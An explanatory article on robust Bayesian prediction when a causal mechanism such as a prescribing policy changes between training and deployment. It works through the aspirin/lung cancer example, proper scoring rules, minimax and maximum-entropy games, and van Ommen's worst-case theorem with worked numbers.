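# Robust Bayesian prediction when a causal mechanism may change between training and use

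## What changes between training and use, and why does it spoil predictions?

Robust Bayesian prediction under a changing causal mechanism forecasts an unknown label, such as a diagnosis, when part of the process that connects the label to the evidence may differ between training and use. Statisticians call the wider problem dataset shift or distribution shift. The source is the setting that supplies the labelled training data, and the target is the setting where people use the predictor. Most statistical learning assumes that the source and target are alike, but a hospital that adopts a diagnostic model from another hospital has no good reason to assume this.

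A common response is to collect some data from the target and adjust the model to them. The robust Bayesian method is meant for cases where nobody has such data yet or there are too many possible targets to sample. The modeller first decides which parts of the process will stay the same and learns those from the source. The modeller then assumes nothing about the other parts and chooses the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

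### A drug, a symptom and a prescribing policy

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small example. A doctor wants to diagnose lung cancer (D) from whether a patient takes aspirin (A) and has chest pain (Z). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. The records do not include smoking.

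Within one hospital, then, aspirin use helps predict cancer because patients who take aspirin are more likely to smoke. A model trained on that hospital's records will learn this association, and using it will improve predictions there. But how readily doctors give aspirin to smokers depends on local practice. At a hospital that gives aspirin to nearly everyone over sixty, for example, aspirin use is only weakly related to smoking. The model will make errors there, mostly for patients who take aspirin, even though cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way at both hospitals.

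*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe it only to patients with advanced symptoms, so a prescription there is a strong sign that severe dementia will soon follow. If a model trained on those clinics' data is then used at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs, it will predict severe dementia within two years for patients who are much further from it. Both cases are thought experiments, but the medical practice in them is fairly ordinary.

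### The graph and its factors

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. For the aspirin case, van Ommen (2019), in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, uses a graph with arrows from D to A, from D to Z, and from A to Z. In the original version of the case, smoking is a hidden common cause of cancer and aspirin use. Van Ommen replaces it with an arrow from cancer to aspirin for simplicity, on the grounds that the difference does not matter for this problem.

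Given the graph, the joint distribution of the three variables is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes:

P(D, A, Z) = P(D) · P(A | D) · P(Z | A, D)

Algebraically, this factorization holds for any three variables. The causal reading adds the claim that each factor describes a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. P(D) is how common the disease is, P(A | D) is the prescribing policy as it appears in the records, and P(Z | A, D) is how cancer and aspirin affect pain. The joint distribution can also be written as P(A, Z) · P(D | A, Z), the form useful for prediction, but those two factors are not mechanisms, and a change of policy generally alters both.

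In the aspirin case, the modeller assumes that the invariant parts, P(D) and P(Z | A, D), are the same in source and target, and estimates them from source data. P(A | D) is the changeable mechanism, which may take any value in the target. Van Ommen marks this in the graph with an extra node that points to A and indicates whether a patient comes from the source or the target.

The assumption that P(D) is the same in both sets of patients is stronger than it looks, and source data alone cannot confirm it. Butler and colleagues list disease prevalence among the factors that commonly vary between patient populations, and a hospital that receives referrals will see sicker people than a family doctor does.

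### How a new policy changes the diagnosis

Bayes' rule turns the factors into a diagnosis. It is easiest to read as odds, meaning the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. For a patient with aspirin use a and pain z,

P(D=1 | a, z) / P(D=0 | a, z) = [P(D=1) / P(D=0)] × [P(a | D=1) / P(a | D=0)] × [P(z | a, D=1) / P(z | a, D=0)]

The first ratio on the right depends only on prevalence, and the last depends only on how pain differs between sick and healthy people with the same aspirin use. Both carry over to the target. The middle ratio depends on the prescribing policy. For an aspirin-taker, it is 9 if people with cancer at the source are nine times as likely to be on aspirin as people without cancer. It is 1 where prescribing is unrelated to cancer risk, and it can also be below 1. The odds of cancer change in proportion to this ratio.

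A predictor that has learned P(D | A, Z) from source records has the source's middle ratio built into it. More records from the same hospital do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Leaving aspirin out of the inputs doesn't help in general either. Chest pain depends on aspirin as well as on cancer, so the link between pain and cancer also changes with the policy. For the dementia case, Butler and colleagues recommend dropping the drug and relying on a biomarker, which works because the prescription has no effect on the biomarker in their graph. In the aspirin graph, van Ommen notes, the only distribution of D guaranteed to stay the same between training and use is the one that conditions on neither input. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose the surgery estimator, which keeps some of the lost information by treating aspirin as though someone had assigned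 it from outside.

### Which kind of shift this is

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of the label given the inputs stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. Under label shift, the label becomes more or less common but the distribution of the inputs given the label stays the same, as when a disease is more frequent at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) defines a change in mechanism as an arbitrary change in the distribution of one variable given its direct causes.

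Label shift is the special case of a changed mechanism in which the label has no causes in the graph and its frequency changes. The aspirin case is neither label shift nor covariate shift, because a new prescribing policy changes both P(D | A, Z), which covariate shift holds fixed, and P(A, Z | D), which label shift holds fixed.

The causal description of a shift matters because the statistical one can be ambiguous. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) sort shifts by the mechanism that changed, and they point out that events with different causes may look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and label. Butler and colleagues give an invented example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the training data to match, but this has little effect.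 The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right repair is to calibrate the measurements.

### Scoring a probability forecast

We need a loss function to measure how badly a forecast fails. Let Q(d) be the probability the forecaster gave to d, the value of D that occurred.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper about weather forecasts, introduced Brier loss. It is the sum, over all possible labels, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true label and 0 for every other. With two labels, the loss is 2(1 − Q(d))², where Q(d) is the forecast probability of the true label. It ranges from 0 for a confident and correct forecast to 2 for a confident and wrong one. Many texts keep only one of the two squared terms, which halves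 the loss. Log loss is −ln Q(d), which is also 0 at best but is infinite when the forecast gives the true label zero probability. A forecast of one half has a Brier loss of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.693, whichever label is true.

Both losses are strictly proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution, and only by stating it. (They count high scores as good. Most of the more recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), turns the sign round so that lower is better, and that is the convention here.) For Brier loss the reason takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of cancer is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

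2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

Only better evidence can reduce the first term. The second is the extra loss from stating q when the truth is p. It is zero on the source for a predictor that has fitted the source perfectly. When the policy changes, p changes but q does not, so the second term is no longer zero.

### The running example

Van Ommen assigns the graph probabilities simple enough to work out by hand. Each of the three variables is either 0 or 1. Half of all patients have the disease, so P(D=1) = 1/2. If A equals D, Z is 1 with probability 1/2. If A differs from D, Z is always 1.

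These numbers are symmetric, which keeps the arithmetic short while preserving the prediction problem. They do not describe real aspirin. For example, they imply that every healthy person who takes the drug has chest pain.

What remains open is the changeable mechanism. Write α for the probability that A equals D. Van Ommen allows one such probability for the sick and another for the healthy; taking them equal gives this joint distribution:

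| | D = 0 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, Z = 0 | α/4 | 0 |
| A = 0, Z = 1 | α/4 | (1 − α)/2 |
| A = 1, Z = 0 | 0 | α/4 |
| A = 1, Z = 1 | (1 − α)/2 | α/4 |

When Z = 0, D equals A under any policy, because a mismatch always produces Z = 1. The diagnosis is uncertain only for patients with Z = 1. Among them, the probability that D differs from A is (1 − α)/(1 − α/2), which depends on the policy.

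Suppose that the source hospital has α = 0.9. (This figure is not from van Ommen's example, which does not specify a source policy.) The probability that D differs from A, given Z = 1, is then 0.1/0.55, or 0.182. A predictor with unlimited source data learns exactly this probability, so for a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, it predicts cancer with probability 0.818.

Its expected Brier loss in the source is an average over three cases. With probability 0.45, the patient has Z = 0 and the loss is zero. With probability 0.45, Z = 1 and D equals A, and the loss is 2 × 0.182² = 0.066. With the remaining probability of 0.10, D differs from A and the loss is 2 × 0.818² = 1.339. The average is 0.164, the lowest that any predictor with the same inputs can achieve at that hospital.

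Let the policy change and keep the predictor as it is:

| α in the target | True probability that D differs from A, given Z = 1 | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.686 | 0.903 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | 1.339 | 1.705 |

At α = 0.5 aspirin use is no longer connected with the disease, and the source predictor does worse than a forecast of one half for everyone. The two have equal Brier loss at an α of about 0.64, so the source predictor can become worse than the constant forecast even if the policy does not reverse.

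At α = 0 the policy has reversed completely, and the predictor's loss is 1.339, the largest it can have under any policy. D always differs from A, so anyone who knew the policy could infer the disease from the prescription with zero loss. The predictor fails because it treats the prescription as evidence for the wrong value of D.

### Laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals

Real hospital records contain the same kind of dependence on local practice. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006 to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. They built separate, deliberately simple models for each type of laboratory test. All the models used age, sex and race. Some added the test's result, and others added only its timing: the hour, the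 day of the week, and the interval since the patient last had the same test. Either the result or the timing improved the forecast for 174 types of test, and for 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, while patients tested at 4 pm had a rate of 93.0% if their count was abnormally low and 91.4% if it was abnormally high. Doctors mostly see patients in the middle of the night if the patients are very ill, so the hour of the test reflects a clinical judgement that is not in the count.

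Compared with the aspirin case, survival is the label, the test result corresponds to chest pain, and the test's timing corresponds to aspirin. The analogy is loose, but a hospital can change the mechanism that sets the timing through a simple policy change. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes how hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. If a hospital extended that routine to every inpatient, a test at 4 am would be a much weaker warning sign.

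Agniel and colleagues did not test their models outside the two hospitals where the models were developed, and they caution that even a more complete model of this sort might be useful only there. Their study therefore shows how much predictive power can rest on a changeable mechanism, but not how much accuracy a model would lose at another hospital. The 2022 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues cites a model that did lose accuracy. It diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays, and was very accurate on new patients at the medical centre that developed it but much less accurate at similar centres elsewhere. The model had come to rely on the text, orientation and colouring of the images, which vary with the equipment, the hospital's policies and the technician's preferences.

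## What game does the robust Bayesian approach set up?

In the aspirin case, the modeller knows the invariant parts but not the target's prescribing policy. The robust Bayesian approach treats the choice of forecast as a game against an adversary who chooses the policy. Van Ommen credits the suggestion of this approach to an early version of the paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues, and takes the game's form from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004).

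### The set of possible targets

Write Γ (the Greek capital gamma) for the set of possible targets. A joint distribution of D, A and Z belongs to Γ if it has the form

P(D) · R(A | D) · P(Z | A, D)

where P(D) and P(Z | A, D) are the factors learned from the source, and R(A | D) is any conditional distribution at all. Statisticians call a set of distributions used in this way a credal set.

The set represents two kinds of uncertainty. Each member describes chance, such as how often a patient with cancer has chest pain under a given policy. The range of members represents the modeller's ignorance of which policy applies, and the modeller does not rank the policies by likelihood.

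In the running example, two numbers describe a policy completely. Let α0 be the probability that A = 0 for a patient with D = 0, and α1 the probability that A = 1 for a patient with D = 1. Every possible target then has this form:

| | D = 0 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, Z = 0 | α0/4 | 0 |
| A = 0, Z = 1 | α0/4 | (1 − α1)/2 |
| A = 1, Z = 0 | 0 | α1/4 |
| A = 1, Z = 1 | (1 − α0)/2 | α1/4 |

The earlier table was the special case α0 = α1 = α. Since α0 and α1 can each be anything from 0 to 1, Γ is a square. At one corner (α0 = 0, α1 = 1) everyone takes aspirin, and at the opposite corner nobody does. At the other two corners, either all of the sick and none of the healthy take it, or the reverse.

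Γ is also convex, which means any mixture of two possible targets is itself a possible target. If half of a region's patients attend hospitals with one policy and half attend hospitals with another, the pooled records look like those of a single hospital with a policy halfway between. The main theorem below depends on this property.

### The order of play

A round of the game has four steps:

1. The adversary picks a distribution P from Γ, which amounts to picking a prescribing policy.
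2. D, A and Z take their values at random according to P.
3. The predictor sees A and Z, but neither D nor P, and states a forecast Q for D.
4. D comes to light, and the predictor pays the loss L(D, Q).

The predictor chooses a complete rule, which gives one forecast Q(· | a, z) for every possible combination of inputs. Choosing the whole rule in advance can give a different answer from seeing a patient's inputs first and then guarding against the worst case for that patient, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes for robust Bayesian problems in general.

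The game treats the mechanism as an adversary, although no hospital sets its prescribing policy to confuse a diagnostic model. In *Robust Probability Updating*, Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) address this objection for a closely related game, in which a quizmaster knows the answer and chooses which clue to reveal. They concede that real senders of information rarely try to be as uninformative as possible and may not be rational beings at all, but they argue that the game is useful because its solution limits the expected loss whatever the unknown mechanism turns out to be.

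In some applications, though, people do react to the predictor. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer whose pricing model uses a car's colour. Customers who can get quotes from a website may pick a different colour to lower their premium, without becoming any less likely to make a claim. They are not trying to make the insurer's forecasts worse. The insurer may not know exactly what they want, but its loss under their actual response cannot exceed its loss under the worst response open to them. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound, although Kühne and colleagues note that it can be loose.

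### Minimax and maximin

For a given target P and rule Q, the expected loss is

E(P, Q) = Σ P(d, a, z) · L(d, Q(· | a, z))

with the sum running over all values of d, a and z. The robust Bayes prediction is the rule that solves the minimax problem:

minimise over Q the maximum over P in Γ of E(P, Q)

In the running example, only patients with Z = 1 have an uncertain diagnosis. For them, suppose the predictor gives probability q to the event that D differs from A. With α now standing for the average of α0 and α1, the expected Brier loss is

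α · q² + 2(1 − α) · (1 − q)²

For a fixed q, this is linear in α, so the worst policy is always at α = 1 or α = 0.

| q | Loss if α = 1 | Loss if α = 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.182 (the source predictor) | 0.033 | 1.339 | 1.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.080 | 0.640 |

The source predictor performs very well or very badly, depending on which way the policy moves. A forecast of 0.6 never performs very well, but its expected loss is at most 0.36.

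The maximin problem reverses the order. The adversary commits to a distribution, and the predictor replies knowing what it is:

maximise over P in Γ the minimum over Q of E(P, Q)

Moving second never hurts a player, because the second player knows what the first has done. The maximin value is therefore never higher than the minimax value. If the two values are equal, the order of play makes no difference, and the predictor can find a robust rule by studying the adversary's problem, which is often easier.

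### Generalised entropy

Once the adversary has committed to a known distribution, what remains is the loss that even the best forecast cannot avoid. Grünwald and Dawid call this the generalised entropy of the distribution. Leaving the inputs aside for now, for a distribution p over the labels it is

H(p) = minimum over q of Σ p(d) · L(d, q)

Each loss function has its own entropy. For Brier loss with two labels, the entropy is the term 2p(1 − p) from the previous section. With any number of labels, the expected Brier loss of forecast q is Σ (q(d) − p(d))² + (1 − Σ p(d)²). The first term is zero when q = p, so H(p) = 1 − Σ p(d)².

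For log loss, the expected loss from stating q when the truth is p is higher than from stating p by Σ p(d) · ln(p(d)/q(d)). This difference is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Σ p(d) · ln(q(d)/p(d)) is therefore at most Σ (q(d) − p(d)), which cannot be above zero because p and q each sum to 1. The best forecast is again p, and the entropy is −Σ p(d) · ln p(d), the Shannon entropy of information theory.

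With two labels, both entropies are zero when the label is certain and largest when p is one half, where they equal 0.5 and 0.693 respectively. Both are concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts. Entropy is concave for every loss function because the expected loss of any one forecast is linear in p, and the entropy at each p is the lowest of these lines.

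### Why the worst case and the greatest entropy go together

The principle of maximum entropy is much older than this game. The principle is to choose, among the distributions that fit a few known facts, such as the average, the one with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid note that people use it widely but have long argued about what justifies it.

The adversary's maximin problem is to maximise entropy over Γ, because entropy is the expected loss that remains after the predictor's best reply. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under regularity conditions, the maximin and minimax values coincide, so the maximum entropy is also the lowest worst-case expected loss the predictor can guarantee. For Brier and log loss, the predictor achieves this by forecasting the distribution in Γ with the greatest entropy. Flemming Topsøe had published the result for Shannon entropy in 1979, and Grünwald and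 Dawid extended it to other loss functions.

The solution of such a game is a saddle point, a pair P\* and Q\* in which Q\* is the best forecast if the target is P\*, and P\* is the worst target for someone who forecasts Q\*. Whenever a saddle point exists, P\* has the greatest entropy in Γ and Q\* is a robust Bayes prediction.

Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for log loss in the case where Γ contains every distribution with a given average. To illustrate the steps with an example that is not theirs, suppose that a patient can have 0, 1 or 2 relapses, and that the forecaster knows only that the average is 10/7. One distribution with this average, p\*, gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These probabilities double with each extra relapse, so p\* belongs to an exponential family. Its general form is p\*(x) = exp(c₀ + c · t(x)), where t(x) is the quantity whose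 average the forecaster knows.

The loss from stating p\* is −c₀ − c · t(x), a linear function of t(x), so its expected value depends only on the average of t(x). That average is the same for every member of Γ, so the expected loss is too. In the example, the losses for 0, 1 and 2 relapses are 1.946, 1.253 and 0.560, falling by 0.693 each time, and any distribution with an average of 10/7 gives an expected loss of 0.956. A forecast whose expected loss is the same under every distribution in the set is called an equaliser rule.

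Because p\* belongs to Γ, this constant loss is the entropy of p\*. For any other P in Γ, the entropy is the loss of the best forecast, which cannot exceed the loss of p\*. So p\* has the greatest entropy in Γ. For example, if patients have either no relapses (probability 2/7) or two (probability 5/7), the average is still 10/7 but the entropy is only 0.598.

No other forecast has a better worst case. Because p\* is one of the possible truths, and any forecast's expected loss under p\* is at least the entropy of p\*, every forecast has a worst-case expected loss of at least that entropy, which is 0.956 in the example. The expected loss from forecasting p\* never exceeds this value, so p\* is robust Bayes.

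A forecast can be an equaliser without minimising the worst-case loss. In the running example, a forecast of one half for every patient has a Brier loss of 0.5 under any policy, yet setting q = 0.6 for patients with Z = 1 guarantees 0.36 or less. The last step of the proof relies on p\* also being the best reply to a member of Γ. One half for everyone is not the best reply to any policy, because it ignores that the outcome is certain when Z = 0.

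None of this is a reason to adopt the worst-case criterion. Grünwald and Dawid say their aim is mathematical unification, and they are neutral on both maximum entropy and robust Bayes. Someone who already accepts one of the two can use the duality to argue for the other, but Grünwald and Dawid warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. Maximum entropy also conflicts with ordinary Bayesian updating, and so does their generalized version. They quote a referee's remark that they had not resolved the conflict but "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

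### What convexity contributes

The two values can differ. Van Ommen and colleagues give an example in which a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A quizmaster names two doors, one of which hides the prize, and the contestant must pick one of them. If the quizmaster has to commit to a strategy first, the contestant can keep the chance of error to at most 1/2. If the contestant has to commit first to a fixed choice for each pair of doors, the quizmaster can raise the chance of error to at least 2/3.

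The gap arises because the contestant cannot compromise between two doors. It disappears if the contestant may toss a coin, which makes the chance of error 1/2 in either order. Someone who states probabilities can compromise without a coin. Brier and log loss are convex in the forecast, so stating the average of two forecasts never gives a higher expected loss than choosing between them by coin toss.

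The adversary also needs to be able to mix targets, which the convexity of Γ allows. If Γ excluded these mixtures, an adversary might gain by choosing at random between two policies, and no single member of Γ would represent that strategy. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026), which extends the theory to an entropy defined on matrices, likewise assumes a loss that is convex in the decision and affine in the adversary's choice.

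### When the predictor sees some evidence

So far the forecaster has had no inputs. The recipe would be useless in the aspirin case without changes, because P(D) is invariant, so the entropy of D is the same for every member of Γ and there is nothing to maximise. The adversary can only affect how informative A and Z are about D.

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, supply the version that this problem needs. They replace the entropy of the label with its conditional entropy, which is the expected entropy that remains once the predictor has seen the inputs:

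H(D | A, Z) = Σ P(a, z) · H(P(D | a, z))

The sum runs over the combinations of inputs. Their principle of maximum conditional entropy is to find the distribution in Γ that maximizes this quantity and predict as if that distribution were true.

The proof that this gives a robust rule relies on Γ being convex. Let P\* be the distribution with the greatest conditional entropy, Q\* the best rule for it, and P any other member of Γ. Because Γ is convex, mixing a small share of P into P\* gives another member of Γ, whose conditional entropy cannot exceed that of P\*. The best rule for this mixture has an expected loss under the mixture equal to the mixture's conditional entropy, and an expected loss under P\* at least as large as the conditional entropy of P\*. Its expected loss is therefore no greater under the mixture than under P\*. Since the loss under the mixture is a weighted average of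 the losses under P and P\*, the rule's loss is also no greater under P than under P\*. As the share of P shrinks to zero, the rule approaches Q\*, so the same holds for Q\*. P could be any member of Γ, so P\* is the worst target for Q\*, and the pair is a saddle point.

The last step assumes that the best rule changes smoothly with the distribution. A second theorem by Farnia and Tse guarantees, without this assumption, that some best rule for P\* is robust. It requires that the loss is bounded, the variables take finitely many values, and Γ is convex and closed (it includes its boundary). It also has a technical condition on the available losses, which Brier loss meets. Van Ommen did not prove that the diagnostic game has a saddle point, but this theorem provides one for Brier loss. Log loss is unbounded, so it still requires the smoothness argument. That argument works in the running example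 if the worst policy is not at an edge of the square.

Some familiar methods are solutions of games like this. Farnia and Tse keep the distribution of inputs the same as in the training data and otherwise fix only certain averages linking inputs to label. The robust rule is then logistic regression under log loss and linear regression under squared error. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) uses the same principle to build classifiers for general entropy functions, with performance guarantees.

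In the aspirin game, unlike these, the distribution of the inputs also changes with the policy, so the adversary has to balance how uncertain the diagnoses are against how many patients have uncertain ones. With α0 = α1 = α, the uncertain patients are those with Z = 1, a fraction 1 − α/2 of the total. At α = 2/3, their uncertainty is at its maximum because D is equally likely to match A or differ from it. But they make up only two thirds of patients, so the expected Brier entropy is 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. At α = 0.6, they are slightly easier to diagnose, with an entropy of 0.490, but they make up 70% of patients, and the expected entropy rises to 0.343. At α = 0.5, they make up 75%, but their entropy drops to 0.444 and the expected entropy returns to 0.333.

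A modeller who looked only for the policy that makes uncertain patients hardest to diagnose would choose α = 2/3 and forecast one half for them, which has a worst-case loss of 0.5. Under the policy α = 0.6, every rule has a loss of at least 0.343. The forecast q = 0.6 guarantees a loss of at most 0.36, so the value of the game lies between 0.343 and 0.36.

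## How is the worst-case prediction worked out?

The bounds on the value of the aspirin game, 0.343 and 0.36, came from trying out particular policies and forecasts. Van Ommen proved a theorem that replaces this trial and error with an exact test of whether a distribution is the worst case. If the game has a saddle point, the predictor can then get the robust forecast under Brier or log loss directly from the worst-case distribution.

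### One line above several curves

Among patients with the same value a of A, a proportion p have cancer. Because P(Z | A, D) is invariant, p determines how well Z separates the sick from the healthy within this group. The average generalised entropy that remains after the predictor sees Z, written fₐ(p), is a concave function of p.

A prescribing policy divides the patients into groups, one for each value of A. The adversary chooses the size of each group and the proportion of it that has cancer so as to maximize the average of fₐ(p) over all patients. The only restriction is that the groups together must contain the right numbers of sick and healthy people.

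The theorem assumes that the generalised entropy is finite and continuous, which is true of Brier and log loss. A worst-case distribution then exists. A possible target P\* is a worst case if and only if there are numbers λ(d), one for each value d of the label, that meet two conditions:

1. fₐ(p) ≤ Σ p(d) · λ(d) for every value a of A and every distribution p over the labels.
2. The two sides are equal at p = P\*(D | a) for every value a that has positive probability under P\*.

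With two labels, the right-hand side is a straight line, with height λ(0) where nobody in the group has cancer and λ(1) where everybody does. If the curves for all values of A are drawn on the same axes, this one line has to lie on or above every curve. It also has to touch the curve of each group that contains any patients, at that group's cancer rate.

Each λ(d) is the expected loss that the adversary can cause on one patient with label d. The value of the adversary's problem is therefore Σ P(d) · λ(d). If the curve for some value a of A lies entirely below the line, the adversary can't increase the expected loss by using that value.

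Where the loss is strictly proper and the line touches a smooth curve away from its ends, the line is a tangent, and its heights are

λ(d) = Σ P(z | a, d) · L(d, P\*(· | a, z))

with the sum running over z. (The formula in the paper has P\*(z | a) as the weight, apparently a misprint, since the paper's worked example uses P(z | a, d).) The right-hand side is the expected loss for a patient with label d and input a when the forecast comes from P\*. Since the left-hand side does not contain a, sick patients must have the same expected loss whether or not they take aspirin, and so must healthy patients. If sick patients on aspirin were harder to diagnose than sick patients off it, the adversary could raise the loss by putting more of the sick on aspirin.

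### Where the prices come from

The proof treats the adversary's problem as a constrained maximisation. The adversary chooses a table of non-negative weights μ(d, a), one for each combination of a label d and a value a of A, instead of a policy. The table describes a possible target if, for each label d, the weights sum over a to P(d). This gives one constraint, and therefore one Lagrange multiplier, for each label value.

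Let F(μ) be the lowest value that any rule Q can give to

Σ μ(d, a) · P(z | a, d) · L(d, Q(· | a, z))

F is concave for the same reason that the generalised entropy is. The tables that satisfy the constraints form a closed, bounded and convex set. F is continuous on this set, so it reaches a maximum there, which means that a worst case exists.

Standard theorems of convex optimisation then supply multipliers λ(d). A table that satisfies the constraints is optimal exactly when it also maximises, over all non-negative tables, the quantity

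F(μ) − Σ λ(d) · [Σ μ(d, a) − P(d)]

where the inner sum runs over a. In this version the adversary may use more patients with label d than exist, but pays λ(d) for each extra unit. The price is the same for every a because the constraints count patients only by their label.

Doubling every weight doubles both F(μ) and the total penalty on the weights. F(μ) minus the penalty can therefore never be positive, since the adversary could then increase the difference without limit by scaling the table up, and it must be zero at the optimum. F is a sum of separate terms, one for each a, because the predictor sees a and can respond to each group separately. The inequality therefore holds within each group. Dividing by the size of the group gives the first condition of the theorem, and equality at the optimum gives the second.

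### The running example under Brier loss

In the running example, the two values of D are interchangeable, so we can look for a rule with a single unknown, the forecast probability q that D differs from A when Z = 1.

The expected Brier loss of such a rule is q² for patients whose A equals D and 2(1 − q)² for the others, which gives α · q² + 2(1 − α) · (1 − q)² overall.

The theorem requires these to be equal:

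q² = 2(1 − q)²

Taking square roots gives q = √2 · (1 − q), so q = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The expected loss is q² = 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343.

The robust rule therefore gives an aspirin-taker with chest pain a 41.4% probability of cancer, where the source predictor gave 81.8%. The prior odds of cancer are 1. In this example, a healthy aspirin-taker always has pain and one with cancer has it half the time, so pain multiplies the odds by 1/2. Aspirin multiplies them by 9 at the source, giving final odds of 4.5, but by only √2 under the worst-case policy, giving final odds of 0.707.

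To find that policy from the adversary's side, suppose that the predictor knows α. The expected loss of the best rule is the share of patients with Z = 1, which is 1 − α/2, times their Brier entropy 2r(1 − r), with r = (1 − α)/(1 − α/2) as before:

V(α) = 2α(1 − α)/(2 − α)

V is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, where D can be inferred exactly from A. Its derivative is zero when α² − 4α + 2 = 0, and the only root between 0 and 1 is α = 2 − √2, where V is again 6 − 4√2. The worst-case α and the robust q are both 0.586, but α is how often A equals D among all patients, while q is how often they differ among patients with Z = 1. Under log loss, α and q have different values.

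Van Ommen left the general conditions for an equilibrium to later work, but in this example we can check the saddle point by hand:

- If α = 0.586, the true probability that D differs from A given Z = 1 is 0.414/0.707 = 0.586. The rule forecasts exactly this, and Brier loss is strictly proper, so every other rule does worse against this policy.
- If the predictor uses the rule, the expected loss is 0.343 whether or not A equals D. It is therefore 0.343 under every policy, including those that treat the sick and the healthy differently, so no policy is worse than α = 0.586.

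The value of the game is therefore exactly 6 − 4√2, and restricting the search to symmetric solutions did not change it. When the policy does not change, the robust predictor does worse than the source predictor, whose loss at α = 0.9 is less than half as large.

### Rarer diseases and unused values of A

The geometric picture also solves the example for other prevalences. The curves for patients on and off aspirin are

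f₁(p) = 2p(1 − p)/(2 − p) and f₀(p) = 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p)

f₁ reaches a height of 0.343 at a cancer rate of 58.6%, and f₀ reaches the same height at 41.4%. A horizontal line at that height touches both, so both prices are 0.343. With a prevalence of 50%, the worst-case policy puts half the patients in each group.

If the prevalence were 55%, the same line would work. The adversary would keep the same cancer rates within the groups and put about 79% of patients on aspirin. The robust forecasts are therefore the same for every prevalence between 41.4% and 58.6%.

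At a prevalence of 20%, no mixture of those two groups has that average, so the worst-case policy gives aspirin to nobody. The line is now the tangent to f₀ at p = 0.2. Its height is 0.111 at p = 0 (a healthy patient) and 0.889 at p = 1 (a sick one), and the value of the game falls to 0.267.

The worst-case distribution now contains no aspirin-takers, so it doesn't determine a forecast for them. The rule must still include one, because a real target may have some. Any forecast will do if it keeps the expected loss for each label at or below that label's limit. For an aspirin-taker with pain, the forecast probability of cancer can be anywhere from 5.7% to 23.6%. If it were outside this range, the adversary could raise the expected loss by prescribing aspirin.

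Van Ommen and colleagues found the same freedom in choosing a forecast in their quizmaster game when the quizmaster never sends one of the possible messages. They point out that the worst-case criterion does not determine which of the permitted forecasts to use, and suggest choosing one by symmetry or a limiting argument.

### Log loss and 0-1 loss

The same steps work for log loss. If A equals D, the expected loss is −½ ln(1 − q), because the loss is zero for the half of these patients who have Z = 0. If A differs from D, it is −ln q. Setting the two losses equal gives q² = 1 − q, so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.618, and the guaranteed loss is 0.481 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The worst-case policy has α = 0.553, which makes the true probability of a mismatch given Z = 1 also 0.618, so both parts of the saddle-point check hold as before.

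Under 0-1 loss, the predictor must name one label, and the loss is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let q now be the probability that the predictor names the label that differs from A when Z = 1. The expected loss is q/2 if A equals D and 1 − q if it does not. The two losses are equal at q = 2/3, where each is 1/3.

| Loss | Robust q | Guaranteed loss | Worst-case α |
|---|---|---|---|
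| Brier | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.586 |
| Log | 0.618 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
| 0-1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

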